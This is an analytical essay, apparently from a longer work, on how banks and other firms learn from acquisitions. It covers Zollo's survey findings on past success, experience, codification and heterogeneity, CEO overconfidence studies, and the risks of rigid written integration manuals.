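S is past success, the share of the bank's earlier acquisitions that its respondent rated 1 or 2 on the scale from −2 to +2. E is the number of earlier acquisitions, C is codification (the number of written tools the bank had, such as manuals, checklists and computer models), and H is the heterogeneity of its earlier deals. The controls are the target's earlier profitability, whether it operated in the same local market, how far the acquirer integrated it, and the sizes of the two banks. The paper's printed equation omits the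 separate terms for E, C and H, but the reported estimates include them.

The weaker test is whether b₁ is negative, and the stronger test is whether b₅ is. The estimates below are from the 2005 version, with S, E, C and H measured in standard deviations.

| | Controls only | With learning variables | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success (S) | – | −0.21*** | −0.14** |
| Experience (E) | – | 0.04 | 0.07 |
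| Codification (C) | – | 0.10* | 0.02 |
| Heterogeneity (H) | – | 0.10* | −0.05 |
| S × E | – | – | −0.18*** |
| S × C | – | – | 0.19** |
| S × H | – | – | 0.14* |
| R-squared | 12% | 24% | 34% |

*p < 0.05, **p < 0.01, ***p < 0.001.

Adding the learning variables doubled the share of the variation in returns that the model accounts for (R-squared), and adding their interactions with past success raised it by another ten percentage points. Both tests came out as Zollo predicted. In the middle column, banks that rated 38 percentage points (one standard deviation) more of their earlier deals as successes had abnormal returns 21 percentage points lower over the next three years.

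In the full model, the effect of past success depends on the other three variables:

effect of S = −0.14 − 0.18E + 0.19C + 0.14H

The next table works this out for several kinds of bank. "High" means one standard deviation above average.

| Earlier acquisitions | Codification | Heterogeneity | Effect of one standard deviation more past success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (about 11) | Average | Average | −14 points |
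| High (about 21) | Average | Average | −32 points |
| High | High | Average | −13 points |
| High | Average | High | −18 points |
| High | High | High | +1 point |

Zollo writes that the problem disappears whenever codification is more than one standard deviation above average. By these coefficients, that is true for a bank with average experience, where the effect changes from −14 to +5. It is not true for a bank with about 21 earlier deals, where more than half of the effect disappears but 13 points remain.

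In the same estimates, the effect of experience is 0.07 − 0.18S. Ten more deals were associated with a return 25 points higher at a bank that rated 10% of its earlier deals as successes, but 11 points lower at a bank that rated 86% of them as successes. The effect changes sign at about 63%. Experience therefore seems to have hurt only the banks that were pleased with their record. Problem-driven search would produce the gain seen among dissatisfied banks, so part of the interaction may come from banks correcting their mistakes.

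Zollo reports the same pattern in the abstract of the 2009 article, though without coefficients. Returns were lower when managers rated their earlier deals highly. This link was stronger at experienced banks and weaker at banks that had written down their knowledge or had more varied experience. Todesco's *And Now, Marchionne, Don't Yield to Superstition*, a Bocconi University article about the paper before its publication, also gives the number of acquisitions as 167 and adds that the problem is more severe in large companies. In the 2005 estimates, larger acquirers had lower returns overall, but the model included no test of whether past success harmed them more.

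### Why variety might protect a firm

To measure heterogeneity, Zollo asked respondents to rate each target's profitability before the purchase on a five-point scale. A bank's score is the average difference between the ratings of every pair of its past acquisitions:

H = (sum of |qᵢ − qⱼ| over all pairs) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Here qᵢ and qⱼ are the ratings of two targets and n is the number of past acquisitions. Four acquisitions make six pairs. If the targets' ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5, four pairs differ by 4 and two don't differ, so H is 16/6, or 2.67. If the ratings are 3, 3, 3 and 4, three pairs differ by 1 and H is 3/6, or 0.5. The average H in the survey was 0.65, so most banks' histories were probably much closer to the second example.

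The measure captures only variety in the targets' profitability. A bank that bought a small rural lender, a large city bank and a chain of branches in another state would score zero if all three had been equally profitable. Zollo chose profitability because an acquirer usually imposes its own methods on a weak target but may find methods worth keeping in a strong one.

His finding that variety protects banks concerns how much a bank's past targets differ from one another, so it is consistent with the evidence that lessons transfer poorly to a new target unlike the past ones. Suppose one bank has bought four healthy targets, while another has bought two healthy and two failing ones. If the next target is healthy, the first bank has more relevant practice. If it is failing, the first bank has no suitable lesson and may not realize this, while the second has two earlier failing targets to compare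 it with.

Varied deals also make it harder for managers to believe that one plan suits every deal. A bank that has used the same plan on healthy and failing targets has probably seen it work better on one kind than the other, which gives its managers a reason to ask why. But variety also leaves them fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

The 2005 estimates fit this trade-off. In the full model, the effect of variety is −0.05 + 0.14S, where S is a bank's past success in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation more variety was associated with a return 9 points higher for a bank one standard deviation above average in past success, and 19 points lower for a bank one standard deviation below. So variety may mainly help firms at risk of overconfidence, and make learning harder for those that already doubt their methods. These estimates are rough, and the direct effect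 of −0.05 could easily be due to chance.

If varied experience protected banks, it probably did so by making managers check whether a plan fitted the next target, rather than by making them more modest. Banks with more varied experience rated more of their deals as successes, with a correlation of 0.47. Zollo also expects the benefit to depend on the task. Where causes are clear and results are easy to measure, variety may only make it harder to identify the best method.

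### Did the survey measure confidence?

Zollo inferred how confident managers were before a deal from ratings they gave in a 1996 survey, sometimes many years later. To predict the result of a 1989 acquisition, for example, he used the bank respondent's 1996 opinion of the bank's earlier deals. By then the respondent knew how the 1989 deal had turned out. If it had gone badly, the earlier deals may have looked better by comparison, which would produce a negative correlation even without overconfidence. The bias could also run the other way if a falling share price made the respondent think worse of every deal.

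Each bank also had only one respondent, so the bank's confidence cannot be separated from that person's generosity as a rater. The respondent was often the head of the department that arranged the acquisitions, who had some reason to rate them well. A second rater at each bank would have shown how closely colleagues agreed.

Banks with more deals also didn't rate a larger share of them as successes, as the correlation between past success and the number of earlier acquisitions was only 0.04. This is compatible with the theory, which holds that the number of deals creates confidence by itself, but it means that the survey doesn't directly show confidence rising with experience. It does show that a favorable view of past deals went with worse returns at banks that had made more acquisitions.

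The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The average target was a small fraction of its acquirer's size, so even writing it off completely would probably have cost the acquirer much less than 21% of its value. The 21-percentage-point difference must therefore partly reflect other things about the bank, such as its other acquisitions or the quality of its management.

Investors may have bid up the shares of banks with a long record of apparently successful acquisitions, and then been disappointed by ordinary results. Zollo compared each acquirer with companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect. If investors trust a long record more than a short one, their disappointment would also grow with the bank's experience, and the stronger test couldn't distinguish that disappointment from managers' overconfidence.

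Managers' ratings of their deals had a correlation of only 0.063 with the returns on those deals. When Zollo calculated returns as what investors would have earned by holding the shares throughout, the correlation fell to −0.004. If the correlations are this weak because returns are too noisy to show how well a single deal went, returns are also a poor way to judge the next deal.

The 167 acquisitions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 29 banks and the three-year periods after one bank's deals often overlap, so the same months of share returns count several times. Zollo reports that allowing for fixed differences among the most frequent acquirers changed the results little, which is somewhat reassuring. The heterogeneity measure also required at least four earlier acquisitions, so the estimates can't show how confidence develops over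 a bank's first few deals.

All the deals were in banking, during a merger wave. Banks usually absorb their targets completely, which makes it hard to trace how a target performed afterward. A company that keeps its targets as separate businesses, each with its own accounts, can see their results more easily and may have less need to judge its skill by counting deals.

### CEOs who take the credit

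Billett and Qian (2008) avoid some of these problems in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* by studying individual chief executives. They followed each CEO's acquisitions and measured the return on the acquirer's shares when each deal was announced, looking for self-attribution bias, the tendency to take too much credit for good results and give too little to luck.

The bias can make acquirers confident even if none of them has any skill. Suppose 1,000 CEOs each make an acquisition, and every acquisition has a 50% chance of success. About 500 succeed, credit their own ability and buy again, and about 250 of those succeed a second time. After a third round, about 125 have succeeded three times in a row, though they have no more skill than the CEOs who failed.

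Billett and Qian found that CEOs' first acquisitions had an average announcement effect of about zero, while later ones had an average loss of 1.5%, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*. CEOs were more likely to buy again when their previous acquisitions had done well, but that success didn't prevent losses on later deals. The sample covered acquisitions of public companies in general, not just banks, and ran from 1980 or 1985 (accounts differ) to 2002.

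The CEOs' own share purchases are a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on memory. On balance, CEOs bought more of their company's stock before later acquisitions than before their first. An executive who expected a deal to destroy value, and made it only to run a larger company, would have little reason to buy more stock. So the CEOs probably believed in these deals, although they may also have had more money to invest by then, or other reasons to think the shares were cheap.

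Billett and Qian also found that investors use a CEO's past deals to anticipate future ones, and that the share price reflects this expectation. Some of the expected loss may therefore come before a deal is announced, in which case 1.5% understates the full loss. As with Zollo's banks, the pattern could also have causes other than confidence, such as a shortage of good targets after the first deal.

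Petmezas and Doukas (2007), in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, likewise found that firms making five or more acquisitions within three years gained less from them than from first acquisitions. The result held after they allowed for merger waves, industry shocks and the possibility that firms that buy so often differ from other firms. They explain it by self-attribution bias, but firms buying this often may also be too busy to handle each deal well. Hayward's finding that small losses in earlier deals led to better results than gains did is easier to explain by confidence, since a small loss gives managers a reason to question their methods.

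Some CEOs may be overconfident before they acquire anything. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) studied large US companies from 1980 to 1994 and classed CEOs as overconfident if they held options on their company's stock until the options expired. Most of these CEOs' wealth was already tied to the company, so it would usually have been prudent to exercise the options earlier. The CEOs who held on made more acquisitions, particularly outside their company's main business, and investors reacted worse to their bids. If overconfident CEOs make more deals from the start, they will be overrepresented among frequent acquirers. Later deals could then look worse on average even if experience had made nobody more confident.

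Billett and Qian's advice to boards would apply in either case. As summarized in INFORMS's *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (2008), a board should judge each proposed acquisition on its own merits and not accept a CEO's earlier successes as justification.

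## What writing lessons down adds

In Zollo's survey of US banks, a high opinion of past deals did less harm at banks that had written down more of their knowledge. Zollo and Winter think that much of the benefit comes while managers are writing a manual, before anyone reads it for the next deal, because they have to decide why they believe past deals went well or badly.

### Three ways to learn from a deal

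Experience accumulation is learning by repetition, with the lessons held in people's memories and habits. A manager who has moved five banks onto new computers may know to bring in extra branch staff on the first Monday, without having told anyone why. This learning takes little extra effort, because people learn while doing work they would do anyway. But Zollo and Winter argue that it works only if the same people stay, the firm notices when results get worse, and staff have a reason to look for a remedy. Acquirers often can't count on these conditions, because their deals are far apart and the results are unclear.

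Articulation means discussing past events together, as in a debriefing, to work out what caused what. The head of systems may think customers left because of errors in the computer conversion, while a branch manager knows that they followed a popular loan officer to a competitor. Neither would learn the other's explanation by repeating their own part of the work. These discussions take staff time that could have gone to other work. Zollo and Winter point out that a very active team therefore gives up the most work by stopping to talk, so it is less likely to stop, however much it could learn.

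Codification, or putting the lessons in writing, takes the most work because people have to discuss them, agree on a text and keep it up to date. Formal procedures also make a firm slower to change its methods.

Zollo and Winter expect firms to use some mixture of all three. They mainly ask when articulation and codification are worth the extra effort.

### What the authors of a manual learn

Researchers have usually valued codification as a way to spread knowledge. A written procedure can reach fifty branches at once, and it remains when its author retires. Zollo and Winter accept this, but think researchers have paid too little attention to how writing a procedure affects the people who write it. To write instructions for a complex task, people have to work out which actions suit which conditions. Zollo and Winter compare this to drafting a research paper, which forces writers to set out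 each step of their argument and often reveals assumptions they hadn't noticed.

Suppose an integration team agrees in conversation that it should "move quickly" after an acquisition. To write this down as an instruction, the team has to decide which systems to convert first, how many weeks after the purchase to start, and whether the schedule also suits a target that is already replacing its computers. Two members may find that one took "quickly" to mean thirty days and the other six months. Checking earlier deals to settle the matter may reveal a problem that the team could have missed in years of talking about them. If all the fast conversions were at small targets, the team can't tell whether speed or size explains the good results.

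Zollo and Winter suggest that, for rare and varied tasks, writing a tool such as a manual may be worth at least as much as using it later. If so, a manual can improve a firm even if nobody ever opens it, because the people who wrote it will go into the next acquisition with a clearer idea of what works. They don't need to have set out to learn anything. Most manuals are only meant to guide future work, but writing one still takes some thought about cause and effect.

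The argument has practical implications that Zollo and Winter did not test. A firm that bought a finished manual from consultants would get the instructions but miss most of the learning. A firm would do better to have the managers of the next integration write the manual than a junior analyst. It would lose some of the benefit when the people who wrote the manual left, even though it kept the text.

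Writing lessons down can also make a wrong explanation look settled. Someone who has to name a cause will probably name one, even if four deals are too few to identify it. In his dissertation, Zollo warns that codifying lessons from too small a sample, or with too little attention, may add to superstitious learning.

### When writing should beat practice

Zollo and Winter hypothesize that articulation and codification become more effective, relative to experience accumulation, when a task is rarer, when it varies more from one occasion to the next, and when the causes of its outcome are harder to identify.

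Zollo and Winter expect every kind of learning to work less well when a task is rare, but they predict that codification will lose less of its power than experience accumulation does. They reason that someone who does a task every two years may not remember what worked last time, as someone who does it every day would. Frequent debriefings are also hard to organize and take people away from their work. If a debriefing takes a team three days, a team with two deals a year spends six days on it, but a team with forty would spend 120, or about half its working year.

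When a company's acquisitions vary, it risks negative transfer, which means using a habit from one deal in another where it doesn't work. Zollo and Winter argue that people can reduce this risk only by deliberately working out how the differences between deals change what works. A company that has bought firms in many industries should therefore gain more from detailed reviews than one that has always bought in its own industry. Some banks in Zollo's survey were already writing separate integration routines for small banks, large banks and targets that were not banks.

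The reasoning about causal ambiguity is similar. When a bank makes several changes at once, repetition tends to reinforce all of them, including any that did harm. People who discuss the deal or write about it can ask which change produced the result. But this hypothesis seems the least secure of the three, because people can't separate causes that have always occurred together just by thinking harder. Reviewers might still help by suggesting that the bank delay one of the changes next time, so that it can compare the results.

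Zollo and Winter remark that firms usually do the opposite of what these hypotheses imply they should. A bank writes detailed procedures for opening an account or making a wire transfer, and a manufacturer does the same for its standard operations, but neither would typically write as much about how to acquire a company. The abstract of the published article, *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*, also notes this contrast.

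Zollo and Winter blame firms' tendency to judge a manual by how much people will use it and to ignore what its authors learn by writing it. Firms aren't necessarily foolish to consider use, because staff may use a guide to opening accounts thousands of times a year, which spreads the cost of writing it. Staff use an acquisition manual only rarely, but each use can be valuable. The average purchase price in Zollo's survey was about $247 million, so advice that improved an average deal by 1% of its price would be worth about $2.5 million, enough to pay for a lot of writing.

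### The tools that banks wrote

Zollo's survey covered eleven written tools. The table's last column shows the average time banks took to add each tool after their first model for valuing a target.

| Tool | Banks that had it | First created by any bank | Average years after valuation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence checklist | 91.7% | 1976 | 0.7 |
| Financial evaluation spreadsheet | 89.6% | 1975 | 0 |
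| Systems conversion manual | 54.2% | 1982 | 0.7 |
| Product training manual | 54.2% | 1980 | 0.7 |
| Product mapping model | 52.1% | 1982 | 1.3 |
| Branch staffing model | 50.0% | 1985 | 2.1 |
| Project management package | 50.0% | 1976 | 2.0 |
| Systems training manual | 45.8% | 1982 | 0.4 |
| Staff training package | 41.7% | 1985 | 2.3 |
| Staff integration manual | 41.7% | 1986 | 1.5 |
| Due diligence manual | 39.6% | 1986 | 0.9 |

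Nearly every bank had a checklist of what to inspect at a target, but only two in five had a manual explaining how to inspect it. A checklist is much easier to write but requires less thought about causes, so on Zollo and Winter's account, people should learn less from writing one.

Most of the tools dealt with particular integration decisions. Wharton Magazine's *Making Mega Mergers Work* gives the example of a bank with 25 products that buys one with 30. Written norms might suggest how to combine the two ranges, and other procedures might cover how to lay out branches or handle job cuts.

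Banks that had made more acquisitions tended to codify more, but the correlation was only about 0.3, and some banks with few deals had as many tools as banks with several times their experience. One very experienced bank kept adding tools during the three years of Zollo's research. It began with tools for converting computer systems, then built a system that tracked what happened to the target's employees each day, and later tried to measure how integration affected customers.

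### Codification and performance in US banks

The best-known test of these ideas, *Deliberate learning in corporate acquisitions* (Zollo and Singh, 2004), draws on the same survey and covers 228 acquisitions by US banks. Deals went better at banks that had codified more of their knowledge, while the number of earlier deals made no difference. Codification helped more when the acquirer integrated the target more deeply. Deeper integration also improved performance by itself, while replacing the target's top managers reduced performance.

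It makes sense that the benefit of writing lessons down would depend on how fully a bank integrates its target. A bank that leaves its target alone has little use for a conversion manual or a staffing model, but one that merges everything has to complete many connected tasks at once. Zollo and Winter expect unwritten experience to be least adequate in that situation.

Zollo's dissertation gives coefficients for an earlier analysis. The next table compares them for two measures of performance: the managers' own ratings of the integration, and the four-year change in the acquirer's return on assets relative to other banks. Each coefficient is the change in performance, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the variable.

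| | Managers' rating | Change in return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Codification | 0.16*** | 0.09 |
| All earlier acquisitions | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Earlier acquisitions in the bank's own local markets | −0.06 | 0.22*** |
| Earlier acquisitions elsewhere | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Level of integration | 0.09 | 0.20*** |
| Replacement of top managers | −0.17*** | −0.30*** |

***p < 0.01. The other coefficients do not differ significantly from zero at the 10% level. The two rows on particular kinds of experience come from separate regressions.

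Banks with more codification rated their integrations more highly, but codification was weakly linked to profit. The same person reported a bank's tools and rated its deals, and someone who had helped write the manuals might well have thought the integrations went smoothly.

A clearer result appeared when Zollo allowed the effect of codification to depend on integration. In simplified form, the regression was:

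change in return on assets = a + b₁C + b₂I + b₃(C × I) + other terms + error

C is codification and I is the level of integration. In the product C × I, both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The coefficient on the product, b₃, was estimated at 0.207 percentage points and was highly significant, while b₁, the coefficient on C alone, was close to zero. The effect of one standard deviation more codification was therefore roughly 0.207 × I percentage points.

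Most banks integrated their targets completely, so complete integration was only about half a standard deviation above the average. When integration was complete, one standard deviation more codification was associated with a return on assets about 0.11 percentage points higher. When integration was one step less than complete, the same increase in codification was associated with a return about 0.19 points lower. The same calculation for unwritten experience is inconclusive because its interaction with integration (0.114) was not statistically significant.

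Even 0.11 points is a lot for one deal. To raise the combined return that much on its own, a target of average size would have to increase its return on assets by about 1.4 points, from a typical 1.0% to 2.4%. Many banks made several acquisitions within the four-year period, so their gains may have added up. But part of the estimate probably reflects other differences between the banks.

### When experience helped too

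In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Knowledge Codification, Experience Trajectories and Integration Strategies* (1998), Singh and Zollo reported on 183 acquisitions. Experience improved performance when a bank's past deals were very similar, and codification improved performance when integration was extensive.

The dissertation's results for local experience are similar. Zollo calculates that an average bank with no earlier acquisitions in its own local markets would earn about $41 million less than its competitors over three years, while one with ten would earn about $74 million more. Earlier acquisitions in other markets brought no such gain.

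This is consistent with the 2004 article's finding that experience had no effect. If local deals help and others don't, a count combining both kinds may show no effect. Experience may also have good and bad effects that cancel out. *Learning of Inertia* (2017), another study of US bank mergers, found that experience made banks more likely to repeat their earlier integration decisions, and that deals where they did so tended to perform poorly.

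The results on codification are harder to reconcile. In the 1998 version, codification helped when integration was extensive, while in 2004 Zollo and Singh reported a strong positive effect overall, which grew with integration. The dissertation's estimates also changed with the method. When Zollo combined each bank's deals from the same year into one observation, general experience had a strong positive effect after all (0.31). The interaction between codification and integration remained positive (0.28), so it is the more dependable result. Whether experience appears to teach banks anything depends on which deals the researcher counts and how.

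### Evidence from outside banking

Zollo and Winter compare how two companies learned to manage alliances. Hewlett-Packard built a database of all its past alliances and asked for a written post-mortem on each. It used these to produce a 400-page binder of criteria to follow and mistakes to avoid at every stage. Its alliance experts also held workshops open to any manager in the company. Corning, a maker of glass and ceramics, deliberately avoided writing its practices down and had newcomers learn from experienced colleagues, as apprentices do.

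Both approaches seemed to work, so the comparison doesn't show that a firm needs a binder. Hewlett-Packard also had a stable team of experts and regular debriefings, either of which may have helped as much as the writing. Zollo and Winter note that Corning's method suffers more when staff leave. But if the people who write a binder learn more from it than the people who read it, Hewlett-Packard would also lose something when its experts left. Both companies had a lot of experience with alliances. Apprenticeship would probably work less well at a firm that forms one every few years, because a newcomer would have little to watch.

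Zollo and Winter cite research by Walston on about 1,000 US hospitals that had gone through re-engineering, a major redesign of how an organization does its work. Hospitals cut costs more successfully when they had developed written guidelines and tools for coordinating the change. Earlier experience with re-engineering made no difference.

The hospital study has an advantage over the bank survey because re-engineering changes the hospital itself, while most acquired banks were small additions to the buyer. But determined managers may have both written more guidelines and cut more costs, so the guidelines may not have caused the savings.

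Zollo and Winter also use two studies of more frequent tasks to see whether experience matters more as a task becomes more common. In Kale's research on joint ventures, codification and articulation were equally important to success, and both explained more than experience did. Mukherjee, Lapré and Van Wassenhove studied quality improvement projects in factories and found that learning by thinking and learning by doing mattered equally. These results fit the hypothesis, since experience did best in the factories. But factories also differ from banks and hospitals in how easily managers can measure results, so frequency may not be the reason.

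### Do better-run banks just write more manuals?

Good management might explain both a bank's good manuals and its good acquisitions, with the manuals themselves contributing little. In Zollo's data, the more codification there was behind a deal, the more profitable the acquirer tended to be, with a correlation of 0.28.

Measuring the change in profit partly guards against this. If one bank always earns 0.3 points more than another, the difference disappears when the researcher subtracts each bank's earlier return from its later one. But the method doesn't help if a bank is improving for other reasons. A new chief executive might cut waste, tighten lending and order the staff to write acquisition manuals in the same year. Profits would then rise after the manuals appeared even if nobody learned anything from them.

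The number of tools a bank had was almost unrelated to its overall return on assets in 1996 (a correlation of 0.001) or to the change in that return since 1987 (0.007). Tools alone did not make banks more profitable, and these results don't support the simplest version of either explanation.

Zollo again found a link with profit only after combining codification with integration. For the average bank, the combination had no clear effect on profit three years after a deal (0.04) but a large effect on the change in profit over ten years (0.49). These estimates come from only about 40 banks. Over ten years, growing profits could also lead to more codification and integration, since a bank can more easily afford staff to write manuals and integrate targets thoroughly.

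Zollo's measure of codification for each deal is another difficulty. He divided the number of tools a bank had in the year of the deal by the number it had at the time of the survey. A bank with two tools, both written before the deal, would score 1, while a bank that had written five of its eventual ten would score 0.5. Every bank's score must also rise toward 1 as the survey date approaches. Codification had a correlation of 0.67 with whether a deal took place after deregulation, so it partly measures how recent the deal was. Comparing each acquirer with other banks in its region removes changes that affected all of them, but not improvements specific to active acquirers.

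A count of tools also gives a careful manual and a careless one the same score. Zollo and Winter acknowledge that codification done badly is likely to produce bad results. Echajari and Thomas (2015) point out in *Learning from complex and heterogeneous experiences* that researchers have not worked out how to do it well. They argue that the level of abstraction matters as well as the amount of writing, and that most firms write too concretely about complex and varied experience. For example, a concrete instruction would be to convert the target's computers within 60 days, while a more abstract one might be to wait until the target's systems are stable, with the reason included. Someone facing an unusual target could do more with the abstract instruction, but it would be less help to a newcomer who needed a schedule.

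To write a good manual, a firm also needs some idea of how its past integrations turned out. Only about 35% of the acquirers in Zollo's survey consistently monitored integration performance, and no more than half consistently tracked even the most basic financial measures. At the rest, the people writing manuals must have relied largely on memory and opinion.

None of these studies separately tests Zollo and Winter's less familiar claim, that authors learn by writing. If a bank with a conversion manual does well, the manual's authors may have learned from writing it, or other staff may have learned from reading it. Researchers could compare banks that wrote their own manuals with banks that bought them, or track a bank's results after its manual's authors left. Better still, a firm with many deal teams could choose half of them at random to write a review after each deal. If those teams did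 better on their next deals than the other teams, even when nobody else had read their reviews, the writing would be the likely reason.

### Getting more from each event

A firm that makes one acquisition a year has little experience to write down, however well its managers write. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) discuss how organizations that experience so few events can learn more from each one, including by studying what nearly happened, imagining what might have happened, and interpreting the same event in several ways.

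Near-misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one bank conversion in fifty fails badly, and one in five comes close to failing. A bank that has made ten acquisitions should expect 0.2 failures and two near-failures. If it studies only failures, it will probably have nothing to study. In a near-miss, the backup system might not have worked, and an engineer happened to notice. The bank would record that deal as a success, although it revealed a serious weakness.

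But people can draw opposite lessons from the same near-miss. They could read the engineer's discovery as a sign that the bank was lucky, or that its staff catch problems in time. Managers who are already confident will probably prefer the second reading and change nothing. Near-misses help predict disasters only if the two have similar causes. A bank that often comes close to missing its conversion deadline may learn a lot about scheduling without learning why customers leave.

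A hypothetical history is an account of what would have happened if some decision or circumstance had been different. After Banc One's trouble in Colorado, its managers could have asked how the conversion would have gone if they had first let the target finish its own change of systems. If they thought it would have gone smoothly, they could have written that down as a prediction to check at the next target with unsettled systems. Without that check, people can imagine whatever result fits their existing beliefs.

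Learning from near-misses and imagined scenarios takes a lot of deliberate thought. Zollo and Winter expect it to usually involve codification, in written documents or computer models, because people have to make their assumptions explicit.

A firm can also learn more from one event by considering several interpretations of it. If customers leave after a bank makes an acquisition, the systems team may blame poor communication, branch staff may blame errors in customers' accounts, and the finance department may blame a cut in deposit rates. The bank can test these explanations before choosing among them. If account errors were responsible, the losses should be greatest at the branches with the most errors. If the rate cut was responsible, they should be greatest among customers with large deposits. An acquisition with forty branches can therefore give the bank forty cases to compare, although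 they are not fully independent because every branch went through the same integration.

March and colleagues do not claim that such methods reliably produce valid knowledge or better performance. They also discuss a conflict between agreeing on an interpretation and finding the correct one. Hundreds of people may have to work together on an integration, and they need a single plan. They won't get one from a manual that offers three explanations for every past problem, but a single explanation may leave them sure of something false. The manual's writers could give one instruction and include the evidence for it, the explanations they rejected and the result that would change their minds.

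## When written rules make the next deal worse

A manual that gives instructions without the evidence behind them can lead to the mistake its writers hoped to prevent. They write down what worked in earlier deals, and colleagues then apply it to a deal where it does harm. This is still negative transfer, but the lesson comes from an official document instead of a manager's own memory.

### How a manual gains authority

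Suppose a bank has bought four lenders and moved each one's accounts onto its own computers within 60 days. Few customers left, so the integration team writes a 60-day limit into its manual. All four lenders had fewer than ten branches and ran common software, but the team leaves this out because it has never seen any other kind of target and doesn't think of these facts as conditions. Head office approves the manual and starts to track every integration against the deadline. Three years later the bank buys a lender with sixty branches and a loan system built in-house. The manager in charge has never integrated a bank and can't tell from the manual that the deadline came from four small, simple deals.

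A more experienced manager might suspect a problem and still comply, because a failure is easier to defend after following the manual than after ignoring it. If every manager meets the deadline, the bank never learns how a slower conversion would have gone, so it gathers no evidence against the rule.

A mistake in a written instruction can also affect every deal until someone rewrites it, whereas a manager's bad habit affects only that manager's deals and usually ends when the manager leaves. Heimeriks, Bingham and Laamanen add in *Unveiling the Temporally Contingent Role of Codification in Alliance Success* that staff may become less likely to challenge the assumptions behind a practice once it is written down.

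Some managers do notice this problem. One manager quoted in *Acquisition integration capabilities and organizational design* (Bauer, King and colleagues, 2024) said, "We have all these checklists, but sometimes they just do not fit."

In the survey of US banks, Zollo found that banks with more codification replaced more of the target's top managers, and that deals with more replacement did worse. Manuals may have made integration smoother while also encouraging banks to remove people they should have kept. But replacing managers could also lead to more codification, because a bank that loses the people who know how the target works may write more down to make up for it.

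### Habits that harden before they loosen

Codification, or putting lessons in writing, could either strengthen a bank's habits or make it question them. Castellaneta, Valentini and Zollo (2018), in *Learning or inertia?*, tested both possibilities on a sample of US bank mergers. Experienced banks tended to persist with their earlier integration decisions, and this persistence was associated with poor results. Low levels of codification made the effect of experience on persistence even stronger, but high enough levels made it much weaker.

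An invented example shows what this pattern would mean for a bank. Suppose each past deal raises the chance that the bank repeats its usual decision by this many percentage points:

effect of one more deal = 2 + C − 0.1C²

Here C is the number of written tools the bank has, out of the eleven in Zollo's survey.

| Written tools | Effect of one more deal on the chance of repeating the decision |
|---|---|
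| 0 | +2.0 points |
| 2 | +3.6 points |
| 5 | +4.5 points |
| 8 | +3.6 points |
| 10 | +2.0 points |
| 11 | +0.9 points |

A bank that stopped after five tools would have made its habit more than twice as strong. It would need ten to bring the habit back to its original strength, and eleven to become more flexible than a bank that had written nothing. The real turning point may be at a different number, but a firm that starts writing down its lessons and then loses interest could end up worse off than one that never started.

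The explanation may be how much of the acquisition process the tools cover. *The impact of experiential and deliberate learning on post-acquisition integration* (Castellaneta and Valentini, 2013), an earlier version of the study, describes the breadth of codification as the deciding factor. A bank with only a systems conversion manual has instructions for converting a target's computers, but none for deciding whether to convert them. If it also has a product mapping model, a staffing model and a due diligence manual, its staff have to measure the target in several ways to use these tools, which makes them more likely to notice that it differs from earlier targets.

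Banks may also have changed their decisions and written more tools for unrelated reasons. Between 1985 and 1995, the banks in Zollo's survey moved toward much fuller integration while adding to their manuals. In data from that decade, a bank that wrote many tools could appear more willing to change its approach because it was following the industry.

In the results on persistence, rigidity was greatest at banks that had written something but not much, which suggests that the danger comes with the first few manuals. One might instead expect performance to follow an inverted U, rising with the first few manuals and then falling as the rules become hard to keep up to date or begin to conflict. *Can Firms Learn to Acquire?* (Zollo and Leshchinskii, 2000) studied 47 US bank holding companies that made 579 acquisitions between 1964 and 1996, almost certainly drawing on the same survey. It found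 that codification improved performance and experience did not. That is an average effect, so it doesn't show whether a bank's second manual helped as much as its tenth, or helped at all.

They also found that investors' immediate reactions to a deal did not depend on how much the acquirer had codified, although longer-term returns did. A bank therefore shouldn't expect to learn that its rules are bad from how its share price moves when it announces a deal. By the time the effect appears in long-term returns, the bank may have applied the same rules to several more targets.

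### Routines for changing routines

If the danger comes from using a manual without checking whether it fits, a firm could keep the manual and add the check. Heimeriks, Schijven and Gates (2012) make this case in *Manifestations of higher-order routines*. They agree that codification creates inertia, which makes a firm's routines harder to adapt to a particular acquisition. But they argue that successful acquirers counter this inertia with higher-order routines, regular ways of deciding when and how to change the ordinary ones. For example, a schedule for converting accounts is an ordinary, or "zero-order", routine, while a rule that two people must look for reasons the schedule might fail at a given target is a higher-order one.

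Heimeriks and colleagues divide these practices into two complementary sets, one for managing risk and one for transferring tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience but find hard to put into words.

Risk management means looking for what could go wrong at each target before committing to a plan. For example, an acquirer can use surveys and focus groups to find out how the target's culture differs from its own, then plan for those differences. *The secrets of successful M&As* (Paton, 2007) reports that the Conference Board, a business research organization, recommended this to acquirers. The Board also recommended that integration specialists lead due diligence, which would let them spot a poor fit before the purchase is final.

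A firm could pass on tacit knowledge by putting someone who worked on an earlier integration on the new team. In the example of the 60-day limit, that person would remember that the four lenders were small and used common software, which the manual doesn't mention. The two sets of practices complement each other because an experienced colleague may notice something that nobody thought to include in a formal risk review. But that colleague may also be overconfident, and a formal review can reveal a risk that people have all learned to ignore after past successes.

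A simple calculation shows when such a check is worth the effort. Suppose a manual adds g to the value of a deal where it fits and takes away h where it doesn't, and that it doesn't fit a share m of the firm's deals. If the firm follows the manual every time, the average gain per deal is:

g(1 − m) − hm

Now suppose the firm checks each target at a cost of k. The check catches a share q of the bad fits, and in those deals the firm puts the manual aside and gains or loses nothing from it. If the check never rejects a manual that fits, the average gain is:

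g(1 − m) − hm(1 − q) − k

The next table uses invented values, all given as percentages of the purchase price. The gain is 2% where the manual fits, and the loss is 4% where it doesn't. A check costs 0.3% and catches three-quarters of the bad fits.

| Share of deals the manual doesn't fit | Always follow the manual | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.70 | +1.55 |
| 20% | +0.80 | +1.10 |
| 40% | −0.40 | +0.50 |

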